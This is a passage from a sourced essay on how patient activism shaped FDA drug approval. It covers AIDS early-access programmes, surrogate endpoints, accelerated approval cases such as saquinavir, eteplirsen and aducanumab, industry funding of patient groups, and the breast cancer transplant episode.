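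The free programme grew much faster than the trials, partly because a doctor only had to contact Bristol-Myers to enrol a patient. In March 1990 Larry Corey, who chaired the executive committee of the government's trial network, said that about 45 people a week were joining the trials and roughly ten times as many were joining the free programme. At that rate the trials would have needed more than a year to find 2,600 participants. Corey thought the programme had hurt recruitment for the trial of long-term AZT users, which most researchers had expected to give the first definitive answer (Pink Sheet, *Bristol-Myers Dear Doctor Letter Will Warn of ddI-Associated Pancreatitis*). By June more than 9,000 people had received ddI from the company and about 1,000 had enrolled in the trials (Medtech Insight, *ddI Expanded Access Program May Be Affecting Enrollment*).

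It's hard to say how much the free ddI programme slowed recruitment to the trials. The government's AIDS trials had recruited slowly before ddI, and Bristol-Myers said its records showed that patients in the programme could not have joined a trial. But the company had an interest in saying so, and nobody had arranged an independent check. Thomas Merigan, the Stanford researcher who had supported looser trials, thought early access was a good policy but badly timed. In Pink Sheet's *AIDS Clinical Study Enrollment Should Be Assured Before Expanded Access*, he said the programme had probably delayed the licensing of ddI and a related drug, ddC, and that researchers should fill the trials before expanding access. That order seems sensible to me, though it makes people outside the trials wait.

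According to *Rates and risk factors for adverse events associated with didanosine* (1994), 21,198 very sick people received ddI through the free programme. When more than 7,500 had enrolled, Bristol-Myers prepared a letter warning doctors that the drug could inflame the pancreas, which can be fatal. But the drug the activists had backed did work. *A controlled trial comparing continued zidovudine with didanosine* found that patients who stayed on zidovudine (AZT) had 39 percent more new AIDS illnesses and deaths than patients who switched to 500 milligrams of ddI a day. Nobody can say how many lives the free programme prolonged, because it had no comparison group.

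### Cell counts and survival

The FDA approved ddI in 1991, before the trials had finished, mainly because the drug raised patients' CD4 counts. CD4 cells are white blood cells that help direct the immune system. HIV gradually destroys them, and people with very low counts catch infections that a healthy body would control. Pink Sheet reported that in early trials with 170 patients, counts rose by 29 percent in the first four weeks, but the gain had shrunk to 14 percent by the twelfth. The FDA compared these patients with earlier ones, whose counts had fallen by 5 to 27 percent over twelve weeks, and also looked at preliminary results from the unfinished trials.

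The CD4 count was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of what patients care about, which here was staying alive and well. People typically carry HIV for about ten years before they develop AIDS, so a trial that counts deaths among healthy carriers takes years, while a blood test can show a change within weeks. Doctors already relied on blood pressure as a surrogate because they had good evidence that drugs that lower it prevent strokes. They had less evidence about CD4 counts. People with low counts got sick, but a drug that raised the count might not keep them well. In 1989 researchers had reported that two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths among patients.

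The accelerated approval rule of December 1992 made this kind of approval official. The FDA could approve a drug for a serious or life-threatening illness if it affected a surrogate endpoint that was "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit and appeared to improve on existing treatments. The company had to run a confirmatory trial, and the agency could withdraw the drug quickly if that trial failed or the company did not pursue it diligently.

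Four months later, researchers in Britain, Ireland and France announced the first results of Concorde, the largest trial of early treatment with AZT. They had randomly assigned 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms to start AZT at once or to take a placebo until they fell ill. From October 1989 doctors could also give AZT to participants whose CD4 counts stayed low. The Concorde Coordinating Committee (1994), in *Concorde*, gave the full results:

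| | AZT at once | AZT later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 877 | 872 |
| Median change in CD4 count after three months (cells per microlitre) | +20 | −9 |
| Alive after three years | 92% | 94% |
| AIDS or death within three years | 18% | 18% |

The difference in CD4 counts lasted for up to three years, but the people who started early did not live longer. Survival was slightly better in the other group, though that difference could easily have been chance. The early group also had more side effects. The committee warned against the "uncritical use" of CD4 counts to judge long-term treatment.

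Concorde compared starting AZT early with starting it late, so it did not show that the drug was useless. The 1986 trial had found a large benefit over a few months in people who were already very ill. Nearly half of Concorde's late group, 418 people, took AZT at some point, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups. But before they fell ill, the early group spent 81 percent of the time on AZT and the late group 16 percent, so a large benefit from early treatment should have been visible. One likely explanation for its absence is that HIV became resistant to AZT.

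Concorde did not discredit CD4 counts altogether. Davis and Abraham, who are critical of surrogates in general, accept that the count was a reasonable guide to survival with AIDS, and credit activists and NIAID with getting it recognised sooner. A surrogate can be good enough for one drug but misleading for another, or even for a different dose of the same drug. In the trial of patients who switched from AZT, both doses of ddI improved CD4 counts, but only the lower dose clearly reduced illness and death.

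### Who changed the rules

Drug companies and conservative economists had complained since the 1970s that the FDA kept good drugs from Americans. For years they got little from Congress, where Ralph Nader's consumer group and its Democratic allies blocked them, as The Public Interest, a conservative journal, lamented. Edgar and Rothman argue that AIDS activists succeeded where these critics had failed. Young people who were dying made the harm of delay visible in a way that an economist's estimate could not. Grossman makes a stronger claim, that the activists permanently changed the purpose of the drug law. It was founded to protect people from bad drugs, and the activists added the fast release of promising ones. ACT UP veterans also take credit for accelerated approval in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, but they add that they soon learned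 that access was not enough without rigorous evidence.

The activists had unlikely allies. The *Wall Street Journal* praised their protests, and the Heritage Foundation, in *Red Tape for the Dying*, used AIDS to argue that the FDA should lose its power to block new drugs. Edgar and Rothman found it ironic that sick gay men, whom Reagan had largely ignored, became the "shock troops" of his deregulation programme.

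Davis and Abraham think the deregulators would have got much of what they wanted without the activists. Reagan's advisers were demanding a change of attitude at the FDA in January 1981, months before doctors reported the first AIDS cases. In 1985 the FDA cut the data that companies had to submit. It approved more than half of that year's new drugs in December, which suggests that managers were chasing annual totals. Even the treatment IND began as part of a 1983 proposal. In Europe, regulators sped up with hardly any pressure from patients. Britain cut its average processing time from 154 working days in 1989 to 67 in 1993, and Sweden and Germany also halved theirs, after complaints from industry.

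Drug makers also shaped the details of the American rules. They persuaded the FDA to extend Subpart E from life-threatening diseases to severely debilitating ones, such as Alzheimer's and rheumatoid arthritis, and to drop a plan for compulsory studies after approval. In 1991 the FDA wanted to limit accelerated approval to life-threatening diseases with no other treatment. Companies lobbied to add "serious" illnesses, according to Jeffrey Nesbit, then chief of staff to David Kessler, Young's successor as commissioner. Although cancer patients had hardly campaigned for it, a committee set up by President Bush recommended approving cancer drugs because they shrank tumours. The FDA's own cancer advisers had rejected shrinkage as a sole basis for approval in 1985.

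Some FDA officials also believed that early access would have come anyway. Ellen Cooper, who ran the antiviral division, told Levi that the agency had always been able to release drugs early, and that writing the power into rules only raised false hopes. Thousands of patients received AZT before it was approved and before most of the protests, which supports Cooper's view. The three AIDS-related requests that the FDA had not granted by July 1988 are evidence against it.

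Davis and Abraham make a good case about how widely the rules applied and the general speed of review, but they are less convincing about access to unapproved drugs. They concede that the epidemic and, to a lesser extent, the activists drove the treatment IND and the import policy. Drug makers were ambivalent about both at first, because they feared that AIDS would distract the FDA from their other products. The industry also had little obvious reason to invent parallel track, in which a company gives away a drug that may not work. The activists seem to have won early access, while the companies and the White House made sure that the faster approval that came with it covered far more than AIDS. William Schultz of Public Citizen, Nader's organisation, had predicted to an FDA committee in 1989 that people would argue for applying any such programme to other diseases.

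### Patient groups and review times

*Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, tested statistically whether patients influence drug approval. Carpenter theorised that the FDA learns more about a drug by waiting, but that delay harms the agency politically, and does so more when patients are organised and the press is covering their disease. The study covered 450 drugs that the agency reviewed from 1977 to 2000. It used a duration model to estimate how different factors changed the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in the next month.

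Reviews were shorter when the richest organisation representing people with a disease had more money, and when the disease received more media coverage. The number of organisations had a less consistent effect. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reported that drugs for diseases with longer hospital stays also tended to be approved faster. Carpenter told the Gazette that market size did not explain the differences. If it had, Viagra would have been approved 20 to 50 times faster than Gleevec, a breakthrough drug for a rare leukaemia.

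These are correlations, and diseases with rich charities and heavy press coverage may also be the ones that reviewers consider most urgent. Earlier research had found that the FDA gave priority to important diseases well before the AIDS epidemic. The study also measured only the time between a company's application and the FDA's decision, while the activists' biggest gains concerned the years before an application. It supports the claim that patients can influence the FDA, but it doesn't show who caused the rule changes.

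In a larger follow-up, *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) analysed 766 drugs, including some that the FDA never approved, and noted that the AIDS drugs after AZT took longer to approve, at least until 1992. They suggest that political pressure faded once patients had one treatment. That doesn't fit the history well, because activists founded ACT UP in the year the FDA approved AZT and held a large protest at the agency the year after. The later drugs may have taken longer because their results were less dramatic than AZT's.

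Extra staff may explain more of the general speed-up in drug reviews than pressure from patients does. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) examined 843 applications and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 extra FDA staff. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which officials expected to pay for about 600 more reviewers. By that estimate, the new staff would have cut reviews by about 20 months. The median review of an ordinary new drug fell by about 13 months between 1993 and 1997.

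## What happened when approval came before the evidence

Accelerated approval had its greatest success with AIDS, the disease that had prompted it. Between December 1995 and March 1996 the FDA approved three protease inhibitors, drugs that block an enzyme HIV needs to make working copies of itself. Harrington reported in *Access versus Answers* (1996) that the amount of virus in the blood fell by 99 percent or more in many people who took the new drugs with older ones. In 1997 American deaths from HIV fell by almost half.

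Two of the drugs, saquinavir and indinavir, got accelerated approval based on blood tests. The third, ritonavir, got regular approval because its maker, Abbott, had already shown that the drug halved deaths over six months among people with advanced AIDS. According to Harrington, Abbott ran a trial that his group, TAG, had designed. In 1994 TAG asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir so soon, and briefly became the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country.

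### The saquinavir letter

TAG's doubts grew out of its experience with ddC, an earlier drug from the Swiss company Roche. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, Harrington (2001) recalled sitting on the FDA's advisory committee in April 1992 as the community's representative. He saw no evidence that ddC was safe or effective, but voted for its use with AZT because most activists wanted it and patients had so little else. The FDA approved ddC on condition that Roche run further studies. Two years later, Roche had sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of the drug but had not run the studies, according to *TAG ACT UP in Hot Fax War*, an article in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV.

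Then TAG heard that Roche wanted accelerated approval for saquinavir. The company had a 24-week trial in 302 people, 99 of whom had taken the three-drug combination it hoped to sell. CD4 counts had risen and virus levels had fallen, both modestly. (Peter Staley, a TAG founder, gave this account in POZ.)

In *Letter to David Kessler* (1994), Treatment Action Group and activists from three other AIDS organisations asked the FDA commissioner to delay approving saquinavir, Roche's protease inhibitor. They argued that too few people had taken the drug for long enough, and that Roche's planned follow-up trials were too small. They also warned that once saquinavir was on sale, researchers might feel obliged to compare each new protease inhibitor with it instead of a placebo. If the two drugs then did equally well, nobody would know whether both worked or neither did.

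Treatment Action Group (TAG) proposed a trial that would give people with CD4 counts below 500 either a placebo or one of two doses of saquinavir, on top of whatever older drugs they chose. The sickest patients would get saquinavir through a separate programme. The trial would enrol up to 18,000 people and last two to five years, according to TAG's *Not So Fast*. With three groups of equal size, two-thirds of participants would receive the drug, so the trial itself would provide much of the early access.

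Roche faxed the letter to scores of activist groups, and a furious argument followed. An anonymous circular called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate told POZ that he had expected to have a protease inhibitor in his medicine cabinet by November. At an FDA hearing that September, a Los Angeles doctor complained that patients were being "protected to death". Martin Delaney of Project Inform made a better argument, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Debate Renewed Over Fast Approval for AIDS Drugs* (1994). He agreed that patients needed better data, but thought activists should demand it without putting accelerated approval at risk. TAG responded by pointing to ddC, which Roche had kept selling without producing the better data it had promised.

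TAG never got its 18,000-person trial, but Roche doubled the size of one of its main trials from 1,500 people to 3,000. In November 1995 Harrington judged in his *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for INVIRASE Brand Saquinavir* that Roche had substantially met TAG's conditions. The FDA approved the drug a month later.

Harrington later argued that the delay had spared thousands of people. The body absorbed little of the approved dose, so the virus could keep multiplying and become resistant, sometimes to the stronger protease inhibitors as well. Roche's medical director dismissed such criticism as hindsight, according to POZ's *Roche Trap*, but Harrington had questioned the dose in 1992, before the trial began. Saquinavir also prolonged survival in people with advanced AIDS, though, so some of them probably died sooner because of the delay. Better drugs arrived within months largely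 by luck, and if they had taken five years, Getty would have had the stronger case.

### Why confirmatory trials run late

TAG had seen that approval changes a company's reasons for running a trial. Suppose a drug would earn $200 million a year and has an even chance of working. Before approval, finishing the trial two years late costs the company $400 million in sales if the drug works and nothing if it doesn't, an average loss of $200 million. After accelerated approval, the drug is already on sale, so finishing late costs the company little if the drug works and brings in another $400 million if it doesn't, an average gain of about $200 million. Companies still have some reasons to hurry, such as insurers' doubts about the drug, but they no longer need to finish the trial to start selling it, which was the main reason.

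Patients also have less reason to join a trial once any doctor can prescribe the drug. Kessler (1994), in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, described this problem with early access programmes, and it is at least as serious after approval.

When a drug is approved before the evidence is complete and later trials disappoint, the regulator may have to withdraw it from patients who believe it is keeping them alive. The FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008. Later trials found no gain in survival, and the agency moved to revoke that use in 2010. Doing so took almost a year and a hearing where many patients pleaded to keep the approval. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 and stayed on sale until 2023.

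Cancer drugs provide the best evidence of how often the promised benefit appears. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) drew on public FDA data to follow 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, each for more than five years. Confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases (43 percent). The FDA nevertheless converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval. Companies withdrew ten, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

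At least nine of the 29 conversions therefore came without proof that patients lived longer or better. In many cases the FDA had accepted another surrogate. Among all 48 conversions from 2013 to 2023, 19 were based on survival, 21 on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and seven on tumour shrinkage. One came despite a negative trial. In *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, an article from the American Association for Cancer Research, Cliff says that the agency gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval. Companies also often test the drug in different patients, usually at an earlier stage of the disease. Thirty of the 48 conversions covered a different use from the original, which can leave the first group of patients without knowing whether the drug helps them.

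The 43 percent doesn't measure how many drugs work, because survival is hard to measure when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug after their cancer grows. Some failures are also to be expected when approval relies on early evidence. How quickly the failed drugs leave the market matters more, and the time to withdrawal improved, falling from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period.

### Eteplirsen

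Families affected by Duchenne muscular dystrophy campaigned hard for a drug called eteplirsen. Duchenne is a genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Their muscles lack a protein called dystrophin and gradually waste away. Most need a wheelchair by their early teens and die in their twenties or thirties. Eteplirsen, developed by a small company called Sarepta, helps muscle cells skip a faulty stretch of the dystrophin gene and make a shortened version of the protein. It could help about 13 percent of patients.

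Sarepta's main trial had twelve boys. Four took a low dose, four a high dose and four a placebo, and after 24 weeks the placebo group switched to the drug. Two boys on the low dose soon lost the ability to walk, and Sarepta left them out of its analysis of walking. To judge the longer-term effect, it compared the remaining ten with untreated boys from Italian and Belgian patient registries. The treated boys walked much further in six minutes. But the distance a boy walks depends partly on effort and encouragement, and the two groups differed in their steroid treatment and physiotherapy.

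The surrogate endpoint was dystrophin. Sarepta's researchers first reported that the share of muscle fibres containing it had risen to 52 percent of normal. FDA inspectors doubted the method, and a more exact test after three and a half years found an average of 0.93 percent of the normal amount. A second study measured twelve boys before and after treatment and found that dystrophin rose by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percent of normal. In *Agency Scientific Dispute* (2016), Ellis Unger, who headed the FDA office responsible for the decision, accepted that this small rise was real but disputed that it was big enough to be reasonably likely to help anyone.

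More than 1,000 people came to the FDA's advisory committee meeting in April 2016, many of them boys in wheelchairs. Of the 52 public speakers, 51 supported approval. One mother had kept a daily log of her son's falls and filmed him doing ordinary tasks. A patient told the committee that 0.9 percent of the normal dystrophin level let him feed himself. The committee voted seven to six that the dystrophin results did not justify accelerated approval. Seven members voted that the walking results did not prove the drug worked, three voted that they did, and three abstained, one of them "torn between my mind and my heart".

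Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled the committee and her own reviewers. Her scientific argument was reasonable, though limited. The reviewers thought patients would need about 10 percent of normal dystrophin for a detectable benefit, but the evidence for that threshold was weak, and a small delay in losing the use of one's arms matters a great deal. Clinicians who treated Duchenne had also supported approval in a letter that UCLA (2016) posted. But Woodcock also told an internal review board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", meaning it might run out of money for its other drugs. Unger appealed, and the agency's acting chief scientist sided with him on the science in a memo, *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016). Commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock and denied that she had given in to pressure. The drug went on sale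 that September at about $300,000 a year per patient.

The dramatic hearing may have mattered less than it seemed to. Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. She had brought reviewers to meetings with families, which some reviewers found intimidating, and 109 members of Congress had written to her urging flexibility.

The AIDS activists had more to offer researchers because they got involved while trials were still being designed. The Duchenne families also gave useful accounts of changes in fatigue, falls and daily tasks, and two committee members who voted no on the walking results regretted that the trial had not measured such things. But the trial was already over, so the families could only ask for a lower standard.

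Unger feared that the drug's dose was too low and that approval would remove the pressure to test a higher one. FDA staff rejected a similar Sarepta drug, Vyondys, which relied on the same surrogate. When an FDA official granted the company's appeal in 2019, he noted that Sarepta was late with the first drug's confirmatory trial (Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*).

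### Aducanumab and Relyvrio

Alzheimer's disease affects millions of Americans, so rarity did not excuse the weak evidence for Biogen's drug aducanumab. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen tested it in two identical trials with a total of about 3,300 participants and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Months later, after analyzing more data, Biogen announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The high dose showed no benefit in the other trial.

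In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee voted on whether a positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The Alzheimer's Association kept pressing for approval. In June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid in the brain, although its staff had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate for clinical benefit. Three committee members resigned. Billy Dunn, who by then headed the FDA's neuroscience office, had told the committee reviewing eteplirsen in 2016 that accelerated approval was "not a rescue strategy" for data too weak for regular approval.

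Few patients benefited from the approval. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. Brain scans had shown swelling or small bleeds in about 40 percent of trial participants on the high dose, mostly without symptoms, and many hospitals declined to use the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, said it would pay for aducanumab only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, which the FDA had required it to finish by 2030.

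The campaign probably did some harm by its own standards. Medicare applied its restriction to every drug of this type that had only accelerated approval. As a result, most patients could not get lecanemab, a similar drug with a clearly positive trial of nearly 1,800 people, for the first half of 2023, until it received regular approval. Lecanemab's modest benefit also suggests that it was reasonable for the FDA to think clearing amyloid might help.

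The case of Relyvrio, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS, ended much sooner. In a 137-person trial run by Amylyx, a small company, patients on the drug declined somewhat more slowly. Patients campaigned for approval, and the ALS Association had put about $2 million in donations into the drug's development. An FDA committee voted six to four against it in March 2022. When the committee met again in September, one of the company's chief executives promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial failed. The committee then voted seven to two in favour, and the FDA approved the drug that month.

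In March 2024 the larger trial, with 664 participants, found no benefit. Within weeks Amylyx took Relyvrio off the market, though patients already taking it could continue for free, and laid off most of its staff. The law did not require the company to withdraw the drug, because Relyvrio had regular approval. Amylyx had made its promise in public, and the trial was already under way when the drug went on sale. Patients got an answer 18 months after approval. Relying on promises is still risky, as Roche had shown with ddC.

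### Who pays the patient groups

In 2016 Sarepta gave part of its presentation time to a charity run by the mother of a boy on eteplirsen. Such links between companies and patient groups are common. That year the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, examined the 42 groups that the FDA had consulted as representatives of patients and consumers about its next agreement with the drug industry. POGO's *Drug Money* reports that at least 39 had received money from drug companies and that 15 had industry people on their boards. One umbrella organisation, the National Health Council, got 77 percent of its funding from the industry. The council's chief executive, Marc Boutin, replied that patient groups held 11 of its 21 board seats and that it never spoke for industry.

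These figures show that the groups had a conflict of interest, but not that money changed what they said. POGO did not compare the positions of groups with and without industry funding, and only three groups had none, probably too few for a useful comparison. Companies may also give to groups that already agree with them. In that case the money changes nobody's opinion, but it gives patients who want faster approval an office and a lobbyist, which patients who want better trials don't have.

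Groups that take industry money do not always take the industry's side. The Alzheimer's Association had sought approval of aducanumab, but within a week of the approval it called Biogen's price for the drug unacceptable. The Treatment Action Group had taken money from the maker of AZT before it challenged Roche. The clearest cases of capture involve particular products. When an FDA committee considered a drug for low sexual desire in women in 2015, the drug's manufacturer had paid at least six of the public speakers to be there, according to the Project On Government Oversight.

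### Access and answers

Gregg Gonsalves, who signed the saquinavir letter and has taken HIV drugs since 1996, is the best-known critic of patient groups that invoke ACT UP. In The Nation, he accuses them of remembering its demand for "drugs into bodies" but forgetting its demand for trials. He says one of his great regrets is how useful ACT UP's early slogan, "the FDA is killing us", was to politicians and companies that wanted weaker rules. His main target is the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would let companies sell drugs without showing even an effect on a surrogate endpoint, and give them up to eight years to produce better data. Gonsalves argues that approval is the only reward the FDA can offer for finishing a trial, so approving a drug early leaves the agency with no further incentive to offer. He would bring back large parallel track programmes. The National Organization for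 Rare Disorders, which accepts industry money, also opposed the bill.

Patients with very rare diseases have a serious objection to the large trials that TAG wanted, because too few people have these diseases to fill them. Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and muscles, affects perhaps 150 people in the United States. In 2025 the FDA rejected elamipretide, the first drug for the disease, although an advisory committee had voted ten to six for it. The Barth Syndrome Foundation protested that the company had spent more than a decade on development and that the agency now offered only a long and uncertain path. In September the FDA reversed itself and granted accelerated approval.

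Parallel track doesn't solve this problem, because a small company may not have the money to give its drug away, a worry Kessler also mentioned in 1994. Gonsalves's argument is strongest for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where a company can recruit thousands of people and has chosen to rely on weaker evidence. For Barth syndrome, the realistic choice is between a small, carefully designed trial and no trial, and patients are right to object when a regulator asks for more.

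### The 2022 law and after

Kessler admitted in the same lecture that the FDA could do better at making sure confirmatory trials were under way when it granted accelerated approval. Twenty-eight years later, in December 2022, Congress gave the agency clear authority to require that a trial be under way before approval. Companies must now report on the trial's progress every six months, and the FDA has a quicker procedure for withdrawing a drug whose trial fails or stalls. Under draft guidance from January 2025, a trial generally counts as under way only if it has started enrolling patients and has a realistic completion date.

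The law deals well with late trials, because a company that has already recruited its patients has less to gain from using approval as a reason to delay. It does much less about trials that finish and fail, because the FDA may withdraw the drug but doesn't have to. Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial in 2023, but Sarepta still won a broad full approval, as Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs* reports. In 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and the FDA restricted it to patients who can walk.

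The FDA has been stricter with another Duchenne treatment, a cell therapy for the heart called deramiocel. It rejected the therapy in July 2025, then agreed to reconsider it after a phase 3 trial met its main goals. In July 2026 its advisers voted nine to three that the results still were not substantial evidence (Fidler, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, 2026). The FDA then accepted two-year follow-up data and postponed its decision from August to 22 November (Pasculli, *FDA Extends Deramiocel Review for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy After HOPE-3 Amendment*, 2026).

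Vyondys and Amondys, two drugs that work in much the same way as eteplirsen, also got accelerated approval for raising dystrophin. Their confirmatory trial took nine years. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that boys on the drugs had climbed stairs only 0.05 steps per second faster than boys on placebo, a difference that could easily have been chance (Beaney, 2025, *Two of Sarepta's DMD drugs fail to meet primary endpoint*). Sarepta blamed disruption from the pandemic and asked for regular approval anyway. The FDA accepted the applications in June 2026 and set a deadline of 28 February 2027 for its decision, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026).

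## When campaigners were wrong about the treatment or the cause

People who live with a disease know things that researchers don't, such as which trials patients will join and which side effects they can tolerate. Their experience is a much poorer guide to whether a treatment works or what made a child ill. In the 1990s, women with breast cancer fought for a harsh treatment that proved no better than the standard one. From the 1970s, parents in Britain and then the United States blamed a whooping cough vaccine for brain damage that often had a genetic cause. Both campaigns persuaded legislators before anyone had established the facts.

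### Transplants for breast cancer

Higher doses of chemotherapy kill more cancer cells, but they also destroy the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. In the 1980s some cancer specialists tried to get round this. They took stem cells from a woman's marrow or blood, froze them, gave her two to ten times the usual dose of drugs and then put the cells back. Tumours often shrank dramatically.

*High-dose therapy*, an account of a medical meeting, describes an early programme at Duke University that gave transplants to women with advanced cancer and a poor outlook. After five years, a fifth of the women were alive and free of the disease, though the treatment had killed 18 percent. But the programme had no comparison group, and the doctors gave transplants only to women whose tumours had already shrunk under ordinary chemotherapy. Those women tend to live longer whatever treatment follows.

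New drugs need FDA approval, but the agency does not review procedures such as transplants, so insurers were the main ones who could refuse them. A transplant cost $80,000 to $150,000 or more, several times as much as ordinary chemotherapy, and many insurers would not cover it because they considered it experimental.

Health Net, a Californian insurer, refused to pay for Nelene Fox's treatment. She paid for it with $212,000 in donations and died eight months later, aged 40. Her family's lawyer, Mark Hiepler, argued that the company had refused in order to save money and that the delay had reduced her chance of survival. In December 1993 a jury awarded the family $89 million, including $77 million to punish the company. The Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Settles Lawsuit Over Denial of Cancer Treatment* (1994) reports that the two sides then settled for an undisclosed sum, probably far less.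 Even so, other insurers agreed to pay for about 65 of Hiepler's clients after the verdict.

For *Health Insurance* (1996), the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, interviewed officials at 12 insurers. Eleven considered the treatment experimental or not yet standard, but all 12 covered it, and only one required patients to join a trial. Seven cited the promising early evidence as a main reason for covering it, and nine mentioned lawsuits or the threat of them. In 1994 the federal government ordered its employees' health plans to cover the treatment whether or not the patient was in a trial, though it conceded that the evidence was mixed. Eleven states eventually passed laws requiring coverage.

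The push for the treatment began with cancer specialists, not patients. Richard Rettig, who co-wrote a history of the episode, told Oncology NEWS International (*The breast cancer HDCT/transplant debacle*) that specialists had legitimized the treatment long before anyone had tested it properly. Hospitals also made good money from it. Young women often said they wanted their children to know they had done everything they could, and *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised* (Mayer, 2005) reports that one transplant unit used that argument in its marketing.

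### The trials that could not find patients

The National Cancer Institute was running three randomized trials, which needed about 2,000 women. A woman who joined one might get ordinary chemotherapy, but outside the trials she could be sure of a transplant, and her insurer would pay for it. Two of the trials enrolled women at about half the expected rate, and a fourth trial closed for lack of patients. GAO reported that only about 5 percent of the women having transplants were in the randomized trials.

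An estimated 4,000 women had transplants in 1994. At that rate, the trials' 2,000 places would have filled in two years if a quarter of the women had joined them instead. Researchers took seven years to enrol about 1,000 women in two studies that they had expected to fill in three years, according to Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation*. Insurers' payments don't explain the whole delay, because some women would have refused random assignment even if trials had been the only way to get a transplant. But the case that early access slowed the research is stronger here than it was for the AIDS drug ddI.

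Until 1999 the best evidence for transplants came from South Africa. In 1995 Werner Bezwoda, a cancer specialist in Johannesburg, reported a randomized trial of 90 women in which those on high doses lived longer. In May 1999 he presented another favourable trial at a conference where three other groups, two American and one Swedish, reported no gain in survival. American auditors then went to Johannesburg and found records for only 58 of the 154 women supposedly in the newer trial. All 58 seemed to have had the high dose. The auditors found no sign of proper randomization in either trial (Weiss, Hudis and Beveridge, 2001, *On-site audits of the two clinical trials reported from South Africa*). Bezwoda admitted misconduct and lost his post.

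One of the American trials also shows why the early results had looked so good. The researchers gave ordinary chemotherapy to women whose cancer had spread, then randomly chose which of the 199 women who responded and entered the comparison would get a transplant. After three years, 32 percent of the transplant group and 38 percent of the others were alive, according to the National Cancer Institute's *High-Dose Chemotherapy for Breast Cancer* (2001). A hospital that gave transplants to all women who responded to chemotherapy would have seen about a third of them alive after three years, and might have credited the transplant.

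Researchers later pooled the trials in two 2011 papers. *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, by Berry, Ueno and colleagues, covered cancer that had spread to other organs. *High-dose chemotherapy with autologous stem-cell support as adjuvant therapy in breast cancer* covered earlier cancer with a high risk of returning. The figures for treatment deaths come from two Cochrane reviews of overlapping sets of trials, *High dose chemotherapy and autologous bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* for the first group and *High-dose chemotherapy and bone marrow or stem cell transplantation* for the second.

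| | Cancer that had spread | Earlier, high-risk cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the pooled trials | 866 | 6,210 |
| Time before the cancer grew or returned | 11.0 months with a transplant, 8.3 without | Longer with a transplant |
| Survival | Median of 2.16 years with a transplant, 2.02 without (possibly chance) | No significant difference |
| Deaths from the treatment | 15 of 437 with a transplant, 2 of 413 without | About eight times as common with a transplant |

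These results don't rule out a small benefit. In the first group, median survival differed by about seven weeks. BIDMC's *Breast Cancer Treatment* (2020) reports that a Dutch team later found a larger gain in one subgroup of women with stage III cancer, of whom 44.5 percent survived, compared with 29.5 percent on standard treatment. But researchers who look at enough subgroups will usually find one that did well by chance, and the pooled analyses found no group that clearly lived longer.

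Estimates of how many women had the treatment range from more than 20,000 (Mayer) to 30,000 (Rettig) and 41,000 (Mello and Brennan, 2001, *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant*). *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?* (Howard, Kenline and colleagues, 2010) counted 15,847 American cases from 1994 to 2005 in a registry that captured about 60 percent of them. That implies some 26,000 in those years alone, so the lowest estimate is probably too low. The treatment killed 3.4 percent of patients in the trials of advanced cancer, and transplant centres gave an upper figure of 6 percent in the mid-1990s. If 30,000 women had transplants, those rates imply that the treatment killed between about 1,000 and 1,800 of them, whereas ordinary chemotherapy would have killed perhaps 150. The women wanted to live longer, so the campaign backfired by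 their own aims.

Once the results were public, use of the treatment fell faster than it does for most discredited treatments. A year after the May 1999 conference, doctors were doing fewer than a fifth as many transplants as at the peak. The decline was just as fast in states that still required insurers to pay, which suggests that patients and their doctors stopped asking for transplants.

### The breast cancer group that held out

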